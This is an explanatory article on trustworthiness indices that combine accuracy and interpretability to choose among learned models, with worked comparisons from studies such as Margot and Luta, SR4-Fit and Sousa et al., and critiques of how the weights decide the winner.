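# Trustworthiness as a combined index of accuracy and interpretability for choosing among learned models

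## Accuracy, interpretability and trust in a learned model

A learned model is a rule for making predictions that an algorithm has fitted to data. For example, a bank can use records of past loans to fit a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. Different algorithms produce different models from the same records, so the bank has to choose one. The most accurate model is often not the easiest to understand. One proposal is to score each model on both qualities, combine the two scores into a single measure of trustworthiness, and choose the model that scores highest on it.

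Freitas (2004), in *A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining*, compared two decision trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a chain of questions about the case, and each question or endpoint is a node. One tree has a dozen nodes and predicts 92% of test cases correctly, while the other has hundreds of nodes and gets 95%. According to Freitas, which tree deserves more trust depends on the problem and the user's preferences. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give the user a procedure for choosing. In 1,000 cases, the large tree makes about 50 mistakes and the small one about 80. Whether 30 fewer mistakes are worth an unreadable model depends on how serious a mistake is and how much the user trusts the 95% figure.

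### Accuracy on unseen cases

Accuracy is how well a model predicts cases outside its training data. To estimate it, analysts set some of the data aside before training (the held-out or test set), fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. For a model that sorts cases into classes, accuracy is usually the fraction of held-out cases it predicts correctly. Testing on the training cases would prove little, because getting those right is trivially easy (Craven, 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*).

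A held-out score can still mislead, most simply because of sampling error. With 300 test cases, a score of 92% has a margin of about three percentage points either way, so a gap between 92% and 95% could be luck. An average score can also hide failures on a rare outcome. *What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) used records of 30,389 heart-failure patients, of whom 18.8% died within a year. A rule that predicted survival for every patient would score 81.2% on those records and miss every death. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) therefore recommends several accuracy measures, including worst-case error and sensitivity (the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies), with separate figures for important subgroups.

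Models that get the right answer from a cue that will not last are more troubling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. They then applied LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. The words behind the predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters. The held-out test could not reveal these flaws because its posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks.

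Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome in both the training and validation data. This is data leakage, where the data include information that will be missing or meaningless when the model is used. Even without leakage, a model can make dangerously wrong predictions when the underlying system changes or when someone applies the model to values outside the range of its data, as Kotanchek, Smits and Vladislavleva (2008) warn in *Trustable symbolic regression models*.

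Models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they support their answers. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested AI systems on 300 questions about leases. Two configurations each got 83.7% of the answers right but scored 84.5% and 91.2% for supporting evidence.

### Interpretability and its proxy measures

Interpretability, which older papers mostly call comprehensibility, is how well a person can understand how a model reaches its predictions. A small decision tree is interpretable because a reader can follow any case from the first question to the answer. A neural network is harder to interpret because it passes its inputs through layers of numerical weights, and most of its internal units don't match any concept used to describe the problem. Craven observed that it is often hard to tell which features matter to a network's predictions, and very hard to tell how they interact.

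One could measure understanding directly. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces a definition that Muggleton and colleagues published in 2018. People from some population study a model briefly, then apply it from memory to classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the model's comprehensibility for that population. But this requires an experiment with people for every model, and a search algorithm may compare thousands of candidates.

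So researchers count something instead. A proxy measure is a countable property that stands in for interpretability:

- for a decision tree, the number of nodes or the depth;
- for a set of if-then rules, the number of rules, or the total rule length (all the conditions in all the rules);
- for a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the number of non-zero coefficients.

*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) describes the number of rules as the typical measure for rule sets, based on the assumption that fewer rules are easier to understand.

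Model size is a weaker measure of interpretability than its popularity suggests. A tree's node count is the same whether its nodes test income and age or an opaque composite score. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) dispute the conventional wisdom that simpler rule models are more interpretable. They focus on plausibility, roughly the likelihood that a user accepts the model as an explanation for a prediction, and a longer rule may be more plausible than a shorter one. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report that several surveys found a poor match between simple size measures and the comprehensibility of classification trees.

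Interpretability also depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a graph of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson would be more comfortable with a handful of weighted features. Neither could make sense of a linear model with thousands of active features, even though they could inspect every weight. Freitas notes that comprehensibility is subjective and varies with the user, whereas model size is a purely syntactic property.

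### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, while trustworthiness is the degree to which the model deserves that reliance. Research on automation treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually credit this wording to Lee and See (2004). *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024) applies the definition to AI tools for spreadsheets. Trust can be mistaken. For example, someone who saw only the newsgroup classifier's 94% accuracy might have relied on it.

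The literature does not reliably distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Lahav and colleagues divide interpretability into comprehensibility and "trustworthiness", but they measured confidence. Fourteen doctors rated their trust in a neural network from 1 to 5 after seeing different selections of evidence about it. Average ratings differed between the selections, though with so few doctors the differences may be noise. The network was the same throughout, so the ratings could change even though its trustworthiness did not.

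Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A person trusts a prediction if they would act on it, and trusts a model if they expect it to behave reasonably once it is in use. Choosing among learned models depends on the second kind of trust. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu, and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can check those reasons against the patient and reject this prediction while still thinking well of the model. A hospital deciding whether to install the model has to judge the model as a whole, before it knows who the patients will be.

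### The combined index

In its general form the idea is

T = f(A, I)

where T is trustworthiness, A is accuracy and I is interpretability, in practice nearly always a proxy rescaled so that higher is better. The function f rises in both arguments: of two equally interpretable models the more accurate gets the higher T, and of two equally accurate models the more interpretable does. A number of this sort is a combined index. The general form does not settle how much accuracy a given gain in interpretability is worth, and the specific formulas differ mainly there.

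Accuracy is evidence of a model's past success, while interpretability lets a person check the model's reasons and so judge whether that success is likely to continue. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) attributes trustworthiness to high accuracy and few errors as well as to interpretability. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) makes a similar distinction between good performance on unseen data, which lets scientists trust predictions whose true values nobody yet knows, and interpretability, which lets them see how the model arrived at those predictions.

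The interpretability score I measures whether a person could check a model's reasons, but T doesn't include the result of that check. Suppose a short list of rules about header words had matched the newsgroup classifier's 94% accuracy. It would score very well on both A and I, but any reader would quickly reject it. T is therefore useful, at best, only before anyone has read the model. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, by Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by adding a third quality, justifiability, which takes existing knowledge of the domain into account.

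No single paper seems to have introduced the idea of combining accuracy and interpretability. The demand for readable models dates back to at least 1983, when Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of rule learning, postulated that the results of machine induction should resemble descriptions a human expert might produce. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that later work rarely addressed this postulate except by equating it with simplicity. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. The weakest required only that predictions improve with more data. The strongest required the system to teach what it had learned to a human, who would then outperform someone who had studied only the data.

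Craven comes closest to the modern formulation. His 1996 thesis lists predictive accuracy and comprehensibility among the criteria researchers most often use to judge learned models. He wants comprehensibility first because users gain confidence in a system when they can see how it reaches its decisions, above all in fields such as medical diagnosis, where the system occupies "a position of trust". He uses trust to argue for comprehensibility and never computes it from the two criteria together. Bratko, in *Machine Learning: Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, went further in one respect, reporting that users in difficult domains often had hardly any interest in prediction and wanted the model for what it taught them.

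Formulas that combined accuracy with simplicity were common by 2004, when Freitas reviewed them, but he discussed them as measures of a model's quality, not of trust. Kotanchek and colleagues built an explicit trust metric in 2008, but they based it on the level of agreement within a varied group of models, assembled so that they agree where there are data and diverge elsewhere. So before 2010, rule learning and data mining had measures of accuracy and simplicity, and used the term "trust", but had no equation that defined trust by combining the two. Even in 2013, Freitas found in *Comprehensible classification models* that the vast majority of the literature judged classifiers by predictive accuracy alone.

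### Pareto dominance

Two models can be ranked without an index if one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every quality and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. The table below gives invented figures for two trees like those in Freitas's example and three other candidates.

| Model | Test accuracy | Nodes | Which tree dominates it |
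|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 88% | 5 | none |
| Tree 2 | 92% | 12 | none |
| Tree 3 | 91% | 40 | Tree 2 |
| Tree 4 | 95% | 300 | none |
| Tree 5 | 94% | 450 | Tree 4 |

Trees 1, 2 and 4 form the front. Tree 3 is larger and less accurate than Tree 2, so there is no reason to choose it based on these two columns alone.

If f rises in both arguments, a model that dominates another always gets the higher T. The model with the highest T is therefore on the Pareto front, and two such indices can differ only in which model on the front scores highest. This applies only to accuracy and interpretability as measured, however. If people found Tree 3, despite its 40 nodes, easier to understand than any of the more accurate trees, it would be on the front with interpretability measured by ease of understanding, but not with it measured by node count.

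Researchers currently use the same idea in symbolic regression, a method that searches for short equations that fit the data. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, judge an algorithm by whether its equations lie on the Pareto front, meaning that they have the best fit available at their length. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, describe choosing one model from the front as a continuing difficulty, especially when only the training data are available.

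### What the two-part index leaves out

Official frameworks for trustworthy AI include many more criteria than accuracy and interpretability. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares several. The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven criteria. "Valid and reliable" roughly covers accuracy, and "explainable and interpretable" covers interpretability. The other five are safety; security and resilience; privacy; fairness; and accountability and transparency. The European Union's expert group also lists seven, including human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment.

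Steinle objects to defining trustworthiness by interpretability and performance alone, because other qualities, such as privacy and security, can get worse as interpretability improves. An adversary may use a model's explanations to recover private information or to copy the model. A lender's small decision tree could also be accurate, easy to read and unfair to some group of applicants, and neither A nor I would measure the unfairness. The two-part index is deliberately narrow and suits a choice among models that are about equal on everything else, or that have already passed separate checks for fairness, privacy and security.

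## Scores that combine accuracy and interpretability, and what they pick

An index needs some way of putting its parts together, and Freitas describes two. A weighted sum multiplies each quality by a weight and adds the results. A product raises each quality to a power and multiplies the results:

Q = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Q = c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × … × cₙ^wₙ

Here Q is the overall quality of a model, each c is its score on one criterion, and each w is a weight. The way the scores are combined matters most for models that do well on one criterion and badly on another. In a sum, excellent simplicity can make up for terrible accuracy, whereas in a product, a score near zero on any criterion brings Q close to zero. A harmonic mean behaves much like a product. The best-known example is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that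 are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

Freitas's example of a product comes from AQ18, a rule-learning program from 1999. AQ18 multiplies two criteria for how well rules fit the data and uses simplicity only when the products are close, so it doesn't multiply accuracy by interpretability. The combined indices below are all sums.

### An early weighted sum

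In 1996 Cherkauer and Shavlik used this formula, which Freitas quotes:

Q = ¾ × Acc + ¼ × (1 − (S + F)/2)

A program tried out subsets of the input features to decide which ones a decision-tree algorithm should be allowed to use, and grew a tree from each subset. In the score, Acc is the tree's accuracy on a validation set, S is its size divided by the number of training examples, and F is the number of features in the subset. Accuracy gets three quarters of the weight, and the two proxy measures, S and F, share the rest.

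The weights determine how many extra nodes a gain in accuracy can offset. With 1,000 training examples, one percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0075 to Q and each extra node subtracts 0.000125, so a point of accuracy offsets 60 nodes. In the earlier table, Tree 2 has 12 nodes and 92% accuracy, and Tree 4 has 300 nodes and 95% accuracy. If both use the same features, Tree 4's three extra points offset 180 nodes, but it has 288 more nodes than Tree 2, so Tree 2 scores higher. With 10,000 training examples, a point of accuracy offsets 600 nodes, and Tree 4 scores higher, although it is no easier to read than before.

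### Predictivity, stability and simplicity

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, added a third quality. Their score applies to algorithms that produce if-then rules, or trees that one can rewrite as rules. They call it an interpretability score, but accuracy is one of its three parts, so it is a combined index in all but name:

index = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

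The weights add up to 1, and Margot and Luta set each to one third. They also tried weights inversely proportional to each score's variance, and report very similar results.

Predictivity compares the model's error on test data with the error of a naive baseline:

predictivity = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

For a numerical outcome, the baseline always predicts the average, and the error is the mean squared error. For a categorical outcome, it always predicts the most common class. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

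Stability measures whether the algorithm finds the same rules when it sees different data. Margot and Luta split the training data at random into two halves, ran the algorithm on each half and compared the two sets of rules with the Dice-Sørensen index:

stability = 2 × (rules in both sets) / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set)

Two sets of ten rules with eight in common score 16/20, or 0.8. Two trees will almost never split a continuous feature at the same value, so Margot and Luta first sort the thresholds into bins and treat those in the same bin as equal. They acknowledge that the comparison is still purely syntactic. If a dataset contains the same feature twice under different names, two rules that pick out the same cases can count as different.

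Simplicity is the smallest total rule length among the candidates divided by the model's own. The simplest candidate gets 1, and a model with four times as many conditions gets 0.25, so the score depends on which other models are in the comparison. One hundred rules with one condition each get the same score as a single rule with 100 conditions. Margot and Luta concede that this "may be debatable". Most people would surely find the 100 short rules easier to use, since they can check each one separately.

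They compared five algorithms on six public regression datasets, with between 209 and 4,177 cases each:

- a regression tree;
- RuleFit, which collects rules from many trees and feeds them into a linear model;
- NodeHarvest, which takes a weighted combination of rules from many trees;
- the Covering Algorithm, which aims for a very small set of rules;
- SIRUS, which keeps the rules that recur across many trees, for the sake of stability.

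Each figure is an average over ten rounds of fitting and testing. The table gives the index, with predictivity in brackets.

| Dataset | Regression tree | RuleFit | NodeHarvest | Covering Algorithm | SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.56 (0.55) | 0.29 (0.74) | 0.54 (0.66) | 0.59 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.60) |
| Machine | 0.52 (0.79) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.56 (0.73) | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.57 (0.46) |
| MPG | 0.63 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.57 (0.78) | 0.61 (0.59) | 0.69 (0.74) |
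| Boston | 0.57 (0.61) | 0.30 (0.74) | 0.52 (0.67) | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.57) |
| Student | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.22) | 0.43 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.24) |
| Abalone | 0.66 (0.40) | 0.26 (0.55) | 0.45 (0.37) | 0.43 (0.39) | 0.76 (0.30) |

SIRUS comes first on all six datasets. RuleFit comes last on all six, although it is the most accurate on five of them.

SIRUS gets the highest score on the Machine and Abalone datasets despite being the least accurate of the five methods. On Machine, where the task is to predict the performance of 209 computers, SIRUS leaves about 54% of the baseline's squared error compared with about 5% for RuleFit, so its error is roughly ten times as large. SIRUS makes up for this with a stability of 1.0 against RuleFit's 0.27, and a simplicity of 0.25 against 0.02. Its overall score is only 0.01 higher than that of NodeHarvest, which is far more accurate.

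SIRUS still ranks first on every dataset if the three average scores are multiplied instead of added, so the form of the index doesn't explain these results. The settings explain more, because Margot and Luta limited SIRUS to ten rules and allowed RuleFit up to 2,000, which accounts for much of the gap in simplicity. They wanted to show how to compute the score, not to rank the algorithms, so they didn't tune them. The table is therefore weak evidence that SIRUS is the better choice for any of these problems.

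A worthless model can also score well on this index. A single rule with a condition that always holds, such as "if age is at least zero", predicts the average for everyone. Its predictivity is 0, but its stability is 1, because both halves of the data give the same rule, and its simplicity is 1, because no rule set is shorter. With equal weights it scores 0.67, more than SIRUS got on Ozone or Machine.

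Margot and Luta come close to making this point when they discuss classification, where they compared a classification tree (CART) with two rule learners, RIPPER and PART, on three datasets. They say the other scores may not be worth looking at if the models aren't accurate enough.

| Dataset | CART | RIPPER | PART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.71 (0.13) | 0.59 (0.12) | 0.34 (0.01) |
| Covertype | 0.79 (0.37) | 0.53 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.50) |
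| Speaker | 0.63 (0.24) | 0.77 (0.31) | 0.60 (0.35) |

Margot and Luta call RIPPER the simplest and most interpretable of the three algorithms, but in their own results CART ranks first on Wine and Covertype, and RIPPER ranks first only on Speaker. They also describe the three as equally accurate, which the Covertype row contradicts. On Wine, CART gets an index of 0.71, though it makes only 13% fewer errors than always guessing the most common quality grade.

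### The score in 2026

Researchers still use versions of this score. In February, *SR4-Fit* (Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) introduced a rule-learning algorithm of the same name and compared it with RuleFit and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. SR4-Fit takes its rules from a random forest, then fits a linear model to the rules and the original features, with a penalty that removes most of them.

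Their interpretability score gives equal weight to four parts: accuracy, stability, the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. They tested the algorithms on elections to the US House of Representatives, training on 2006–2013 and predicting 2014–2016 from the make-up of each district. SR4-Fit had the highest score on each of the four sets of features they used.

| Features | Random forest | RuleFit | SR4-Fit |
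|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.508 | 0.582 | 0.643 |
| Standard | 0.502 | 0.645 | 0.659 |
| Expanded | 0.502 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Previous (adds the last winner) | 0.524 | 0.6542 | 0.6548 |

The lead over RuleFit on the last row is 0.0006. Over the 30 runs, the scores of these two algorithms had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.24. Even the largest lead, 0.06 on the minimum features, is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The lead over the random forest is more convincing.

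The models were about equally accurate. With the minimum features, the random forest classified 99.5% of districts correctly, RuleFit 99.7% and SR4-Fit 99.9%. Accuracy has a weight of one quarter, so if it entered the score without rescaling, SR4-Fit's higher accuracy adds about 0.0005 to its lead over RuleFit. The two algorithms also had identical stability, so nearly all of that lead must come from the number and length of the rules.

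The paper also reports results on six standard datasets. On one, about diabetes among Pima Indian women, the interpretability score was 0.467 for the random forest, 0.205 for RuleFit and 0.183 for SR4-Fit. The random forest ranked first, although it is the least readable of the three models and the paper describes random forests as black boxes.

The index also does not account for what the features mean. The strongest predictors in the election data were two party percentages. Krishnan and Hougen's February paper describes them as shares of registered Democrats and Republicans, but their September paper describes them as shares of the vote in earlier elections. The score would be the same under either description, although anyone deciding whether to rely on a forecast with 99.9% accuracy would want to know which is right.

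### Taking accuracy out of the interpretability score

The September paper, Krishnan and Hougen (2026), also titled *SR4-Fit*, extends the algorithm to numerical outcomes and introduces a Rule Understandability Score (RUS), which leaves accuracy out:

RUS = ⅓ × stability + ⅓ × (1 − number of rules) + ⅓ × (1 − conditions per rule)

Both counts are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the models. RUS excludes accuracy so that a plot of accuracy against understandability can show which models Pareto-dominate others. If RUS included accuracy, accuracy would count on both axes, and a model could look easier to understand simply because it predicted better. Keeping accuracy separate also means the comparison needs no weight between the two qualities, though RUS still needs weights among its own three parts.

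Counting rules and conditions separately, with equal weights, may still not separate 100 short rules from one long one. If those two models were the extremes of the comparison and equally stable, the single long rule would get full marks for the number of rules and none for length, the 100 short rules would get the reverse, and the models would tie again.

The table below shows the average results, with accuracy first and RUS second. Accuracy here is F1 for classification and R² for regression. R² is close to Margot and Luta's predictivity.

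| Task | SR4-Fit | RuleFit | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, classification | 0.915 / 0.699 | 0.887 / 0.629 | 0.911 / 0.251 | 0.944 / 0.489 |
| Elections, regression | 0.673 / 0.936 | 0.672 / 0.910 | 0.646 / 0.595 | 0.758 / 0.080 |
| Six public datasets, classification | 0.816 / 0.735 | 0.812 / 0.735 | 0.775 / 0.320 | 0.832 / 0.477 |
| Eight public datasets, regression | 0.637 / 0.931 | 0.596 / 0.900 | 0.548 / 0.714 | 0.644 / 0.080 |

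SR4-Fit dominates RuleFit and the decision tree in every row, although it only ties with RuleFit on understandability in the third. The random forest is always the most accurate, so nothing dominates it. That leaves SR4-Fit and the random forest as candidates. On the eight public regression datasets, SR4-Fit's R² is 0.007 lower than the forest's, but it uses far fewer rules than the forest's 8,000 to 9,000. The loss in R² is harder to dismiss on the election regressions, where it is 0.085.

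The same paper keeps a four-part index that includes accuracy, because a single number is appealing. The index gives a quite different and much less clear-cut impression of SR4-Fit than the average plots do. SR4-Fit comes first in 16 of the 38 comparisons across the election and public datasets. On the election features that include the last winner, RuleFit now leads SR4-Fit by 0.6544 to 0.6541, reversing the tiny gap from February.

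The index can also rank an unstable model first. Without the party percentages, the decision tree comes first on two of the four feature sets for election classification. Krishnan and Hougen warn that its rules changed substantially from run to run, with stability close to zero, so they couldn't be relied on for a consistent interpretation. Stability is one of the index's four parts, but because the index is a weighted sum, high scores on the other three can make up for low stability.

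### Trust and performance side by side

An earlier study, *Machine learning models' assessment* (Sousa, Paredes and colleagues, 2024), measured trust and performance separately. It used data from 1,544 patients admitted to a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal, with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The task was to predict death within six months. The study compared four learned models with GRACE, the points-based risk score that clinical guidelines recommend.

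For performance they used the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases that a model correctly identifies). This is the square root of a product, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would score 0. For trust they used three measures:

- stability, here meaning whether similar patients get the same prediction, from −1 to 1;
- confidence, the width of the 95% confidence interval around the geometric mean, where narrower is better;
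- interpretability, the rank correlation between the model's most important features and those of GRACE.

| Model | Geometric mean | Sensitivity | Stability | Interval width (points) | Agreement with GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 72.1% | 84.0% | 0.506 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 68.2% | 0.634 | 12.3 | 0.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.4% | 71.6% | 0.606 | 11.3 | 0.26 |
| Decision tree | 72.0% | 70.8% | 0.648 | 17.7 | 0.66 |
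| Rule-based model | 74.7% | 73.4% | 0.506 | 11.2 | 0.83 |

Sousa and colleagues judge the rule-based model, which their own team developed, to be the best compromise. It has the highest geometric mean, and its ranking of features is closer to GRACE's than any other learned model's is. But it ties with GRACE for the lowest stability, and it identifies fewer of the patients who go on to die (73%, compared with 84% for GRACE). Sousa and colleagues say that missing such a patient is usually the worse error, so a hospital that gives weight to this might well keep GRACE.

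Leaving sensitivity aside, none of the five models dominates another on the geometric mean and the three trust measures, so these figures don't eliminate any model. The paper's verdict therefore depends on how the measures were weighed against each other. A single index would have concealed this, but the paper reports every column, so readers can see it and weigh the measures differently.

Their unusual measure of interpretability is based on whether the model relies on the same features as current practice, not on whether a doctor can follow it. This is closer to the justifiability that Martens and colleagues proposed. GRACE gets a perfect 1 by definition, and a model that used a real but neglected risk factor would score lower for it.

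### When the more accurate networks earn less trust

In *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis*, Parra, Ojeda and colleagues (2021) also compared models with expert judgement. They trained three neural networks to recognise ocular toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that damages the retina, from 160 photographs of the back of the eye. An ophthalmologist had outlined the lesions in each diseased image.

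Their trust score asks whether the network used the lesions. For each diseased image that the network classifies correctly, an attribution method called integrated gradients gives every pixel a score for its contribution to the prediction. A statistical test then checks whether pixels inside the lesions tend to score higher than those outside. The trust score is the share of these images where they do, at the 5% significance level. (The printed formula has the two outcomes the wrong way round, but the worked examples follow this reading.)

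| Network | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

VGG16 and ResNet18 are image networks that had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. They were much more accurate than the small network but got much lower trust scores. Parra and colleagues conclude that trust should count alongside accuracy in choosing a model, but they don't combine the two. An equally weighted average would be 0.71 for the small network, 0.59 for VGG16 and 0.54 for ResNet18, so the small network would rank first even though it misses a quarter of the diseased eyes.

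The test set had only 32 images, and the reported sensitivities imply that 16 of them were diseased, so each trust score depends on at most 16 images. The low scores may also reflect the attribution method, since the authors tried only one and suggest testing others. Even so, the result is a warning like the one from Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier. VGG16 got 31 of the 32 images right, but for most of the diseased ones the test found no sign that it was relying on the lesions.

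### Scores for explanations

Large neural networks don't produce countable rules, so some recent scores evaluate the explanation that a separate method gives for each prediction. They usually test its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. A faithful explanation can still be hard to understand, so these scores measure something different from interpretability.

Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, combined faithfulness with accuracy:

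CS = α × F1 + (1 − α) × E

E is the average of four faithfulness measures. They test how much a prediction changes when one removes the words that the explanation marks as important, and when one keeps only those words. The paper rescales every part to run from 0 to 1 and reports results for α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

They were mainly interested in privacy. They rewrote three collections of text with methods that add random noise to hide the original wording, trained five language models on each version, and explained the predictions with four methods. They thus used the score mostly to compare privacy settings, although the formula doesn't include privacy. On news articles and on customer reviews, the same setting scored highest at all three weights (α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). On a set of short film reviews, the original text scored highest at 0.25 and 0.5 (0.593 against 0.590 at 0.5),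 and one of the privacy settings scored highest at 0.75 (0.693 against 0.669).

In the same study, the smaller versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 0.12 to 0.29 higher than the larger versions in all nine combinations of dataset and weight. Dhaini and colleagues recommend the smallest model that is acceptable for the task. The models were trained on noisy, privacy-protected text, so the recommendation may not carry over to ordinary data.

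Weights like α are easy to misread. A high α favours accuracy in the formula, and most of the paper uses it that way, but one passage in the discussion describes 0.75 as the setting that favours explainability most.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, published a Trust Score in August that leaves accuracy out completely:

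T = α × R + β × F, with α = β = 0.5

R is robustness, which is high if adding a little noise to the input hardly changes the explanation. F is fidelity, which should measure whether the features marked as important in the explanation affect the model's output. The score applies to a model together with the method used to explain it.

The Trust Score was tested on 253 records of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar, with 83 features. The test used a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network, each in an ordinary version and a regularised version, which is constrained to keep it from fitting the training data too closely. Each version was explained with LIME and with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to their contributions. Of the 12 pairs of model and explanation method, the regularised random forest with SHAP had the highest Trust Score,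 0.871, and the ordinary XGBoost with LIME had the lowest, 0.640.

The Trust Score, T, doesn't include accuracy, so it can rise while the predictions get worse. For the neural network, regularisation cut the AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.999 to 0.888. T rose from 0.729 to 0.807 with SHAP and from 0.812 to 0.835 with LIME. T may therefore help in auditing explanations, but someone who used it alone to choose a model could pick a much less accurate one.

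There is a more basic problem with fidelity. The printed formula is

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top features)| / |f(x)|

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here f(x) is the model's prediction, and the authors remove a feature by replacing it with its average. According to the paper, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula does the opposite. If a prediction of 0.8 falls to 0.2 without those features, F is 0.25, and if it doesn't move at all, F is 1. An explanation that lists irrelevant features would therefore get full marks.

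This affects which pair ranks first. The published Trust Scores match the printed formula, but replacing F with 1 − F, which gives fidelity its stated meaning, puts the ordinary XGBoost with SHAP first at about 0.68 and lowers the regularised random forest with SHAP to about 0.55. Yet the paper describes the explanations for XGBoost with SHAP as uninformative, because fidelity was 0.62 whether 3 features were removed or 82. So neither version of the score gives a ranking that is safe to use.

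### What a first place is worth

These studies show that people can compute such scores from ordinary data and that the scores often separate the candidates clearly. On Ozone, for example, SIRUS scores 0.63 and RuleFit scores 0.29. Such scores are useful if an analyst has already decided that stability and short rules matter and wants to apply that decision consistently to many models.

Showing that the winning model deserves trust is much harder, because it requires a test outside the index. Researchers could check whether high-scoring models remain more accurate on data from later years or other hospitals, or whether experts who read them catch more of their mistakes. None of these papers reports such a check on its score. Parra and colleagues say that a study with ophthalmologists could help validate their score, and Dhaini and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Margot and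 Luta suggest a survey to find the largest set of rules that people would be willing to use, which would at least base the measure of simplicity on people's stated preferences.

It also matters who built the winning model. Krishnan and Hougen designed both SR4-Fit and the scores on which it did well, and Sousa and colleagues preferred their own team's model. This doesn't make the results wrong, but both teams were free to choose what to measure. Margot and Luta's comparison is more reassuring because the Covering Algorithm, which Margot had helped develop, never came higher than second.

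## What goes wrong when two qualities become one number

With just two qualities, accuracy A and interpretability I, the weighted sum and the product become

T = wA + (1 − w)I

T = A^w × I^(1 − w)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. In the sum, the rate of exchange is constant: one point of accuracy is always worth w/(1 − w) points of interpretability. In the product, the constant rate applies to percentages. With equal exponents, doubling the accuracy makes up for halving the interpretability, so losing a point of interpretability costs more when a model has little of it to begin with.

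Like any index that rises with both qualities, these formulas rank a model from the Pareto front first if both weights are above zero. The guarantee is weaker when a weight is zero, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states for weighted sums, because a dominated model can then tie for first. The problem is how the formulas choose among the models on the front.

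### The weights can decide the winner

Margot and Luta weighted accuracy, stability and simplicity equally. The table shows their scores on the Machine dataset, with the index recalculated for heavier weights on accuracy and the remaining weight split equally between stability and simplicity.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Stability | Simplicity | Index, accuracy 1/3 | Index, accuracy 1/2 | Index, accuracy 2/3 |
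|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.515 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.560 | 0.603 | 0.645 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.572 |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.520 | 0.588 | 0.655 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.413 | 0.548 | 0.682 |

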